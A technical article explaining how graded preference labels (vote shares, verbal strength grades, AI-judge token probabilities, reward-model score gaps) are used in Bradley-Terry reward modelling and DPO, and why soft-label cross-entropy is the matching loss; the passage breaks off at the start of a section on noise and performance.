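# Graded preference labels in the preference-based training of sequence models

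## Scores, preferences and the binary label

Preference-based training methods adjust a language model, or any other sequence model, using comparisons between outputs. A human or machine judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the model produce answers like the preferred one more often. Developers use these methods for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places preference-based training between two other stages of current practice: instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers token by token, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

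Most preference data record only the winner of each comparison, which is a binary label. Some use a graded label, which records more, such as the share of judges who chose the winner or a verbal grade like "slightly better". What a model learns from a graded label depends on the loss used to fit it.

### From tokens to scores

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It works from left to right and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The likelihood of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of these probabilities:

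π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of y, and π, for "policy", is the model. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.09. Programs work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here about −2.41, in natural logarithms). Each further token can only lower the total, so long outputs tend to have low likelihoods. The same product also applies beyond text, and *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for an agent's whole course of actions in an environment.

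A preference pair consists of a prompt, two outputs y₁ and y₂, and a judgement between them. In the example used throughout, seven of ten judges prefer y₁ and three prefer y₂. The judgement is q = 0.7, the target probability that y₁ is preferred.

Many training pipelines first fit a reward model to such pairs. This network takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). Engineers usually build it, as Lambert explains, by adding a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal representation at the last token into the score. The score has no unit and no natural zero. Training uses the difference between the scores of the two outputs in a pair, s = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

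### The Bradley-Terry model

A score difference can be any real number, while a preference probability lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function converts the first into the second:

sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The logistic function equals 0.5 at s = 0, approaches 1 as s grows and approaches 0 as s falls. Its inverse is the logit, or log-odds, logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). For the ten judges the odds are 7 to 3, so logit(0.7) = log(7/3), about 0.85.

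The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the preference probability is the sigmoid of the score difference, p = sigmoid(s). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its original form, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Taking the score to be the logarithm of the strength gives the sigmoid form.

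The assumption restricts which preferences are possible, because it makes odds multiply. If judges prefer A to B at 7 to 3, and B to C at 7 to 3, the model implies that they prefer A to C at 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways real judges can depart from the model. Their preferences can be circular when different attributes decide different comparisons, and annotators can differ from one another. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the more general point that there may be no set of scores whose differences reproduce the true log-odds. Most work in the field adopts the model anyway, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems right. The main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, replaces the sigmoid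 with the cumulative normal curve and, according to Hamilton and colleagues, usually yields very similar fits, so the choice between the two curves usually matters little.

Adding the same constant to both scores leaves p unchanged, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt.

### A loss without a minimum

Suppose that the dataset records only that y₁ won. Maximum likelihood then says to make the recorded outcome as probable as possible, which means minimising

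−log p = −log sigmoid(s) = log(1 + e^(−s))

This is the standard loss for reward models, and it amounts to logistic regression on score differences. When the two scores are equal, s = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, which *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) takes as the baseline of random choice. The slope of the loss in s is −(1 − p), which is always negative because p never reaches 1, so a larger s always lowers the loss.

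| Score difference s | Predicted probability p | Loss −log p | Remaining push 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

In the table, the loss keeps falling as s rises past 0.85, the value at which the prediction matches the judges. The loss falls more and more slowly but has no minimum at any finite s, so training on a single binary label always pushes s higher.

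Statisticians knew of this problem long before reward models. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that Bradley-Terry estimates stay finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first. With only two items, each must have beaten the other at least once. A pair of answers that appears in the data only once does not meet this condition.

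In practice, s does not grow without bound. The same weights produce all the scores, so the network cannot set each one separately, and a change that widens one gap may narrow another. Engineers also stop training early; Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice for reward models. The size of s on a given pair therefore reflects the length of training and the other pairs in the dataset, and the label contributes only a sign. These limits are not always enough. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) names preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

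### Direct preference optimization

A reward model is only a means to an end. In the classical pipeline a second stage trains the language model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model and apply the binary loss to the language model itself. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the objective of that second stage: maximise the average of

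r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over outputs y drawn from the model π. The reference model π_ref is usually the language model as it stood before preference training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and the positive number β (beta) fixes the price of moving.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Define a new distribution π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x), and the task is now to minimise it. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, the optimum is π = π\*. The best policy is the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of the score.

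2. Take logarithms and solve for the score: r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Every score function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy determines the score up to a term that depends on the prompt alone.

3. Insert this into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) is a sum over all possible outputs, far too many to compute, but it is the same for both outputs of a pair and drops out of the difference.

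4. Replace the unknown π\* by the model π in training, and minimise −log sigmoid(s) as before.

The term β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of an output: the model's own likelihoods now do the work of the scalar score. Write h for the log-ratio margin, the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios before multiplication by β:

h = log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

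Then s = βh, p = sigmoid(βh), and the DPO loss for a recorded win of y₁ is −log sigmoid(βh). (Notation varies in the literature. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use h in the same sense but write τ for β, while *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) includes β in its h.)

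Training normally starts from π = π_ref, where h = 0 and p = 0.5. Each step raises the log-likelihood of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with weight β(1 − p). To match the ten judges, h has to reach 0.85/β, so the likelihood ratio between the two answers must change by a factor of (7/3)^(1/β). A modest preference can therefore require a large change in likelihood. The factor is about 4,800 at β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and about 5.4 at β = 0.5, their setting for summarising Reddit posts.

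DPO's loss also has no minimum when one answer always wins, and this causes more harm than it does with a separate reward model. The Bradley-Terry model then needs an infinite score difference, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy gives the losing answer probability zero whatever the value of β. In that limit, the KL penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect. They argue that the two-stage pipeline avoids the worst of this because regularisation makes reward models underfit in practice, which keeps their scores finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks that protection.

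### Seven to three, recorded as a win

Suppose the dataset keeps only the majority verdict in the running example, a win for the first answer. A vote of ten to nothing or six to four would have produced the same record. Without the three dissenting votes, nothing keeps s finite. If the dataset had kept all ten votes as separate records, seven would have pushed s up and three would have pushed it down, balancing at p = 0.7. The cross-entropy loss for soft labels produces the same balance from a single record.

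Binary labels can preserve the strength of a preference if each label comes from a single randomly chosen judge. Suppose that 70% of a large population of judges prefer the first answer in each of many pairs like this one. About 70% of single-judge labels will then favour the first answer. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note, a reward model trained on enough of these labels converges on the true probabilities if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. But the majority of ten judges favours the first answer about 90% of the time, if ties are decided by a coin toss, so a model that learned perfectly from majority labels would settle near s = 2.2 instead of 0.85. Using more judges per pair therefore makes the distortion worse if the dataset keeps only the majority verdict.

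Averaging also needs many similar pairs, and a dataset of free-form text may contain few. When there are few labels, even properly sampled ones can misrepresent the true preference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 that looks like certainty after a few labels. With three judges, all three will choose the favoured answer about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

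Binary labels also lose information when judges agree on every comparison but the gaps in quality differ in size. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) illustrates this with three routes across a grid: a good one, a bad one, and one slightly worse than the bad one. An expert who ranks all three pairs records which route is better in each, but not that the gap between the good and bad routes is wider than the gap between the bad route and the slightly worse one. Adding more judges who agree would not recover this information, because the share of votes for a route does not necessarily measure how strongly the judges prefer it.

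### An early label between 0 and 1

The modern form of preference-based training has included targets other than a plain win from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and asked contractors to compare video clips of one to two seconds. A contractor could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers stored each answer as a distribution over the two clips, with all the weight on the winner or, for a tie, half on each (q = 0.5). They discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare, rather than recording them as ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) later addressed ties in DPO.

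In the data of Christiano and colleagues, the label q is 0, 0.5 or 1, and only 0.5, a tie, gives the score gap s a finite target. With half the weight on each clip, the loss is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and therefore at s = 0. For wins, they found it helpful to assume a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however large the true difference. This assumption keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and limits the effect of one wrong label, but a win still has no finite target because the loss keeps falling as s increases.

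## Where graded labels come from and what the numbers mean

The obvious label for a tie is 0.5, but the meaning of a label such as 0.7 depends on its source. In the running example, it is the share of judges who prefer the first answer. Other datasets take their labels from one annotator's choice between grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", from the token probabilities of a language model acting as a judge, or from the gap between two scores. Whatever the source, training uses the label as the probability that a judge prefers the first output.

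### Shares of votes

The simplest way to get a soft label is to count. If M judges compare the same two outputs, and judge i casts a vote lᵢ that equals 1 for y₁ and 0 for y₂, then

q = (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_M) / M

This label doesn't require anyone to choose a scale. It estimates the probability that a judge drawn at random from the same population would choose y₁, which the Bradley-Terry model also predicts.

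M is usually small, which makes the share imprecise. The standard error of a share is √(q(1 − q)/M), or about 0.14 for seven votes out of ten. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so a vote of seven to three does not establish that most people prefer the first answer. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 judges. With three judges, the only possible labels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A unanimous vote for the first answer gives a label of 1, which, like a binary label, has no finite target for s.

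A share of the votes also doesn't show why judges disagree. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) names several sources of noise in human labels, including subjectivity and changes in one annotator's judgement between occasions. Seven votes to three could mean that 70% of people firmly prefer the first answer, or that everyone finds the choice hard and picks the first answer 70% of the time. One vote per judge cannot separate these cases, but asking each judge twice would.

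Most datasets have no repeated votes, but agreement rates give a rough idea of typical shares. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic found that their crowdworkers agreed only about 60% to 70% of the time. If a share q of judges prefers the more popular response, two judges drawn at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If every pair had the same share, those agreement rates would correspond to shares of about 0.72 to 0.82. Real shares vary from pair to pair, but this estimate is still useful for checking labels from other sources.

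### Share and strength

The share of judges who prefer one answer to another does not measure how strongly they prefer it. If every judge finds A slightly better than B, the share for A is 1. If half the judges strongly prefer C to D and the other half strongly prefer D to C, the share for C is 0.5, the same as for two answers that nobody can tell apart. A reward model fitted to these shares would push the scores of A and B apart without limit and give C and D equal scores, even though the choice between C and D matters much more to every judge.

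Averaging the strengths instead of the votes does not remove the difficulty, since the grades for C and D still average to zero on a scale from −3 to 3. An average can even reverse the majority. If six judges find A slightly better (+1) and four find B much better (−3), A wins 60% of the votes, but the mean grade is −0.6, which favours B. Neither result is a mistake, because a vote share counts every person equally, while a mean grade gives more weight to people with stronger preferences and assumes that one person's "much better" is comparable with another's.

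A small change to the Bradley-Terry model makes the relation between share and strength exact. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise in people's judgements vary from prompt to prompt. Writing c for the noise on a given prompt, the preference probability becomes

p = sigmoid(s / c)

A share of 0.7 fixes the ratio s/c at about 0.85 but does not determine s. A gap of 0.85 with c = 1 produces the same votes as a gap of 8.5 with c = 10. In the unanimous slight preference for A, s is small and c is far smaller. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets c = 1 everywhere, and strength can be inferred from a share only under this assumption. The inference is sound if judges are equally consistent on all prompts, which seems unlikely for a dataset that mixes arithmetic with poetry.

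### Turning verbal grades into numbers

For strength ratings, annotators state directly how much they prefer one response to the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe a typical scheme that NVIDIA used for a public dataset. Annotators chose "much better", "better" or "slightly better" for either response, or declared both responses invalid. The researchers coded the six grades as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers meaning that the annotator preferred the first response. They offered no tie option, to keep annotators from avoiding a choice.

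These codes record only an order. The step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3, and the procedure does not make the codes probabilities. Some developers avoid having to interpret the codes by discarding most of the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's team collected four grades for Llama 3, then treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and dropped the pairs with weaker grades.

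Developers who want a soft label have to pick the numbers themselves. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for a four-level scale and call such assignments arbitrary, since no model of how people choose grades stands behind them. (Their own method learns the boundaries between grades from the data.) Another option is to pass the code k of the grade through a sigmoid with an adjustable slope. The same words can then end up with very different numbers:

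| Conversion | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Much" or "significantly" better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level scale, evenly spaced | 0.75 | 1 | no such grade |
| Four-level scale, set by hand | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| sigmoid(0.3k) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| sigmoid(2.2k) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Both slopes in the table come from Khorasani and colleagues, who tuned a competing method of this kind for a comparison. They tried four slopes and kept 2.2 because the language model trained with it scored highest on a separate reward model. This is a sensible way to tune a training method, but it means that the 0.90 for "slightly better" is a setting that worked well in training and doesn't imply that 90% of judges would agree.

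### The unbiasedness condition

Liu and colleagues try to give the grades a meaning in terms of shares. Let Z be the number attached to the grade that a randomly chosen annotator gives. Their condition is

E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)

The expected grade equals the probability that a random member of the population prefers y₁. Individual annotators may be far off as long as their errors cancel out. The researchers compare this to a weight-guessing competition Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds for an ox that weighed 1,198.

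For binary labels, the condition reduces to the usual assumption that each label is the vote of a random judge. With a tie option, a population preference of 0.8 meets the condition if, for example, 60% of annotators choose y₁ and 40% call a tie, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that some mix of grades meets the condition for any preference within the range of the scale. When the condition holds, graded labels can replace binary votes without changing the expected cross-entropy loss.

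One proposal for helping annotators is to define the grades in their instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population think y₁ is better, and "slightly worse" would mean that 25% do.

The proof shows that people could grade in this way, not that they do. Annotators who follow ordinary instructions grade their own preference. If all of them slightly prefer A, every label is 0.75 while the share is 1. In the running example, if all ten judges hold mild views, seven give 0.75 and three give 0.25, and the average is 0.6 instead of 0.7. More generally, if the people on each side use the same grade a for their own favourite, the average label is

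½ + (2a − 1)(share − ½)

This equals the share only if a = 1 or the judges split evenly. Mild grades pull the average towards 0.5, so ordinary strength ratings probably fail the condition whenever people use mild grades.

Under the proposed guideline, annotators avoid this error by estimating what other people prefer instead of reporting their own preference. Someone who likes y₂ better but expects 75% of people to choose y₁ has to mark y₁ as slightly better. This works only if annotators have a good sense of public taste and their errors cancel out. Errors are less likely to cancel for shares than for guesses at an ox's weight, which can always be too high or too low. When the true share is 1, nobody can guess too high, so every error lowers the average. Rounding causes a further bias. If the true share is 0.6 and every annotator knows it, all of them will choose the nearest grade, 0.5,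 but the condition would need 40% of them to choose 0.75.

The experiments of Liu and colleagues cannot show whether human grades satisfy the condition, because they include no new human grades. The researchers computed preference probabilities with a reward model and drew the grades in proportions that satisfy the condition by construction. A cheap, direct test would be to collect ratings under the guideline, show the pairs marked "slightly better" to new judges, and see whether about three-quarters of them agree.

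### How far annotators agree on strength

A grade can have a fixed numerical meaning only if different annotators use it in similar ways. Researchers usually measure this with the quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Three to five people annotated each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, and Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw grades, which they call moderate agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a lower kappa of 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 annotations, and only 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each.

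Kappa is much higher for the processed datasets, in large part because the researchers removed annotations that disagreed. It is 0.878 for the final version of HelpSteer2-Preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for its successor, which has more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 annotators. For both datasets, the researchers kept the three annotations of each pair that were closest together and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. In HelpSteer2-Preference, these two steps alone raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. The researchers then averaged the three grades, rounded the result, and excluded pairs that rounded to zero from reward-model training.

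These rules also remove the information about vote shares. The scale has no zero, so two grades of opposite sign can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. If three grades include both, their average is a third of a point in one direction or the other, which rounds to zero. Grades of −1, −1 and 1, a two-to-one vote for the first response, therefore become a tie, and the pair is dropped. In every pair that remains for training, the retained annotators agree on the winner, and the size of the grade reflects only the strength of their preference. A developer who converts HelpSteer's "slightly better" to 0.75 is assigning a 25% chance of dissent to pairs on which the retained annotators were unanimous.

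Grades may also depend on who manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the grades for general, scientific and coding prompts peak near "better" in both directions, while those for multilingual prompts peak at the tie. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and a different company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators, explicitly or not, to be more or less decisive. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the two companies' annotators graded different types of prompts. If the companies caused the difference, "better" does not mean the same thing throughout the dataset.

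### Probabilities from an AI judge

A language model can compare far more pairs than human annotators can, and it can supply a graded label for each. Kim and colleagues list three ways to obtain one: ask the model several times and average its verdicts, ask it to state a number, or look up the probabilities of the tokens with which it could answer. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses token probabilities, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the judge:

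1. The prompt contains the context, the two outputs, marked (1) and (2), and a closing phrase that asks for the preferable one.
2. The researchers record the log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that the model assigns to "(1)" and "(2)" as its next token.
3. They compute q = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂)), which is the same as sigmoid(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). If the two tokens have probabilities 0.60 and 0.15, q is 0.8.
4. They swap the two outputs, repeat the procedure and average the two values of q for the same output.

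The swap is meant to counter position bias, the tendency to favour an output because of its place in the prompt. People may have a mild form of it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of position bias of between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

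Averaging over both orders makes the label symmetric but does not always recover the judgement the model would give without position bias. Suppose a judge model would give y₁ a probability of 0.7 without this bias, and that being first adds 2 to an output's log-odds. The model then gives y₁ a probability of about 0.95 when y₁ comes first and about 0.24 when it comes second. The average is 0.59, whereas averaging the log-odds would recover exactly 0.7 if the bias is a constant shift. A model that always picks the first output produces a label of 0.5 for every pair, the same label it would produce if it had carefully judged the outputs equally good. It is therefore worth keeping both values and checking how far apart they are.

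When the researchers relabelled the original pairs in popular datasets, including Reddit TL;DR (summaries of forum posts) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the soft labels clustered between 0.95 and 1.0. To get a wider spread, they built new pairs of closer quality by matching winning responses from the datasets with responses from PaLM 2-L. Many of the new labels fell between 0.7 and 0.9. The clustering near 1 was therefore partly due to the original pairs, whose responses this judge could easily tell apart.

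Two comparisons suggest that these labels are overconfident as estimates of human preference. If 95% of people preferred the winner, two random judges would agree about 90% of the time, but OpenAI and Anthropic found only 60% to 70% agreement among their crowdworkers. Similarly, a judge with calibrated labels of 0.95 or more would match the human choice at least 95% of the time, but the paper on geometric averaging itself reports about 80% to 85% agreement between humans and language models. Neither comparison uses the same judges on the same pairs, so neither shows how large the error is.

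A token probability describes how likely the model is to write "(1)", and nothing in the procedure ties that to the share of people who would choose the first output. The prompts may also push the probability toward 0 or 1. For the summaries and the helpfulness dialogues, the prompt asks the model to explain its choice first, and once the explanation has named a winner, the final token is nearly determined, however doubtful the case was. Querying the model repeatedly, with a new explanation each time, would capture more of that doubt. Without explanations, repeated sampling only estimates the token probability that a single query gives directly. In either case, a developer who wants the label to stand for a share of people has to compare it with human votes on a sample of pairs.

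### Gaps between scores

Some datasets contain separate ratings of each output but no comparisons, and the difference between two ratings can serve as a grade. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses from 0 to 4 and then compared them, so the rating gap can be checked against the preference grade. The correlation is high, at 0.90, but the annotators gave the ratings and the comparison in the same session, so the two are not independent.

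The gap between two ratings is also coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so a label of 0.5 would have been wrong for nearly half of those pairs. The gap is noisy too, because it combines the errors of both ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that annotator agreement on helpfulness initially had a kappa of 0.465, which quality control raised to 0.706. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models performed comparatively poorly when trained on preferences derived from rating gaps. They suspect that people apply different standards when they rate responses one at a time. Converting even a precise gap into a probability would require choosing a scale.

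The conversion looks more natural with a reward model, because under the Bradley-Terry model the sigmoid of a score gap is already a probability. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used this to grade a dataset of binary labels. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, averaged the ten score gaps for each pair, and took the sigmoid of the average as the soft label. In one pair from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, one reply refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the other supplies an address. The mean gap is 9.16 in favour of the refusal, which gives a label of 0.9999. In another pair, the recorded winner answers a request for study advice with "That's a tough one", while the loser is a full and sensible answer. The mean gap is −5.86, and the resulting label of 0.003 reverses the human verdict.

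About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean gap, even though the models had trained on those labels. To test the gaps, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by gap, divided them into groups of 500 and compared the recorded labels with GPT-4's choices. The two matched for 95.6% of pairs in the group with the largest gaps, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the most negative gaps. Pairs with larger gaps are evidently more likely to have a label that a judge would agree with, at least when GPT-4 stands in for human judges.

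A label of 0.9999 would mean that about one judge in 10,000 prefers the reply with the address, but training ten models on one binary label per pair provides no evidence for that proportion. The loss for binary labels keeps falling as s rises, so longer training on the same data would tend to widen the gaps and move the labels closer to 0 and 1, even with no new judgements.

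## Cross-entropy as the matching loss for a graded label

The usual way to fit a soft label is to weight the loss for each possible outcome by the label:

L(q, s) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), with p = sigmoid(s)

This is the cross-entropy between the label and the prediction. At q = 1 it reduces to the binary loss −log p, and at q = 0.5 it is the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for ties. For any label strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at the finite score difference where the predicted probability equals the label.

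### Gradient and minimum

The sigmoid simplifies the formula. Since log p = s − log(1 + eˢ) and log(1 − p) = −log(1 + eˢ), the loss becomes

L(q, s) = log(1 + eˢ) − qs

Its derivative in s is eˢ/(1 + eˢ) − q, which is p − q, the prediction minus the target. Training therefore raises s when the prediction is below the label and lowers it when the prediction is above, with a force equal to the error in probability. That force never exceeds 1, so a single badly predicted pair has a limited effect on s. The second derivative is p(1 − p), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in s and has only one minimum, at s = logit(q). (It is still not convex in the weights of the network that produces s.)

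For the seven-to-three vote, the minimum is at log(7/3), or 0.847:

| Score difference s | Predicted probability p | Loss for q = 0.7 | Excess over the minimum | Gradient p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.082 | −0.200 |
| 0.847 | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.727 | 0.116 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.507 | 0.896 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 3.000 | 2.389 | 0.300 |

If the dataset had recorded the vote as a plain win, the loss at s = 10 would be almost zero. With the soft label it is 3.0, because the loss also counts the three dissenting votes and so penalizes overconfidence.

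### The entropy floor

Setting p = q gives the lowest possible loss for a label, which is its entropy:

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

For q = 0.7, the lowest possible loss is H(q) = 0.611 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), so a loss well above zero does not by itself indicate a poor fit. Training can remove only the excess, L(q, s) − H(q), which equals the KL divergence between the label and the prediction.

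The lowest possible loss depends on how strongly the judges agree. It is 0.693 for q = 0.5, 0.500 for q = 0.8 and 0.199 for q = 0.95. A model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 whatever the labels are. If every label in a dataset is 0.7, that model's loss is only 0.082 nats above a perfect model's, compared with 0.495 nats if every label is 0.95. Losses on two datasets are therefore comparable only after subtracting each dataset's average label entropy. This isn't possible with one vote per pair, because each recorded label has zero entropy and the true shares are unknown.

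### Proper losses and their links

Cross-entropy is not the only loss with its minimum at p = q. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, set out the general theory. Let ℓ₁(p) be the loss when the first output wins and ℓ₀(p) the loss when it loses. If the first output wins with probability q, the expected loss is

qℓ₁(p) + (1 − q)ℓ₀(p)

A loss is proper if p = q minimises this expression for every q, and strictly proper if p = q is always the only minimiser. Log-loss, whose expected value is the cross-entropy, is strictly proper, and so is squared error.

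The hinge loss lacks this property. It is max(0, C − s) for a win and max(0, C + s) for a loss, where C is a fixed margin. For any q above 0.5 and below 1, the expected hinge loss is lowest at s = C. Labels of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore have the same target, and the strength of the preference affects only how strongly training pushes s towards it.

For any differentiable proper loss, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to p is (p − q)w(p), where w is a nonnegative weight function. The weight is constant for squared error and 1/(p(1 − p)) for log-loss, so log-loss gives more weight to errors when p is near 0 or 1.

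A reward model produces a score rather than a probability, so the loss also needs a link: an increasing function ψ that converts probabilities to the scale of the score. By the chain rule, the slope in the score is

(p − q) × w(p) / ψ′(p)

The canonical link satisfies ψ′(p) = w(p), so the weights cancel, leaving p − q. For log-loss, integrating 1/(p(1 − p)) gives log(p/(1 − p)), so the canonical link is the logit and its inverse is the sigmoid. *Supervised Learning* (Nock and Menon, 2020) defines the canonical link as minus the derivative of the lowest achievable expected loss. For log-loss, that lowest value is the entropy H(q), and −H′(q) is again logit(q).

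A proper loss with its canonical link is called a matching loss, a term that Reid and Williamson trace to earlier work by Helmbold and colleagues and by Kivinen and Warmuth. The loss can also be derived from the sigmoid by requiring its gradient in s to be sigmoid(s) − q. Integrating over s gives the soft-label cross-entropy, log(1 + eˢ) − qs, plus a constant. Assuming the Bradley-Terry model and requiring a gradient of prediction minus target therefore determines the loss up to a constant.

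Reid and Williamson also show that a matching loss is always convex in the score. Other combinations can be non-convex. For example, squared error combined with the sigmoid has a factor of p(1 − p) in its gradient, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the model is confidently wrong.

A strictly proper loss doesn't protect against bad labels, because it fits a corrupted share as closely as it would fit the true one. If each vote has a probability α of being flipped by accident, the expected share changes from q to (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). With 10% of votes flipped, a share of 0.7 becomes 0.66, and the target for s falls from 0.847 to 0.663.

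### One soft label or ten votes

The loss log(1 + eˢ) − qs is linear in q. Averaging it over seven wins and three losses therefore gives exactly the loss for a single label of 0.7:

(7 × L(1, s) + 3 × L(0, s)) / 10 = L(0.7, s)

The gradients agree too, since 0.7(p − 1) + 0.3p = p − 0.7. A dataset can therefore store either the share or the ten votes behind it with the same result, as long as training processes the votes together. This is why the unbiasedness condition of Liu and colleagues concerns only the average grade. If the loss were the squared difference between s and the logit of the label, the share could not replace the votes, because the logit of a single vote is infinite.

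Soft labels therefore have the same target as randomly sampled votes, but less noise. Suppose s = 0 and the true share is 0.7. A single random vote gives a gradient of −0.5 with probability 0.7 and +0.5 with probability 0.3, so the average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.46. An exact label of 0.7 gives −0.2 every time. If the label is the observed share from ten votes, the gradient's standard deviation equals the share's standard error, about 0.14.

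This advantage assumes a fixed number of pairs. If the number of votes is fixed instead, ten votes can go to one pair or be spread over ten. Averaging reduces the voting noise equally well either way if the pairs have similar shares, but the ten pairs cover more prompts. Spreading the votes may well be better when judges' time is scarce and new outputs are easy to generate. The argument for concentrating them is that a large network can memorise its training data. Fitting a single vote exactly would require an infinite s, whereas a share of 0.7 is fitted exactly at s = 0.847.

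### Why less noise should help

Liu and colleagues turn the reduction in noise into a statement about performance on new data. Their argument has five steps.

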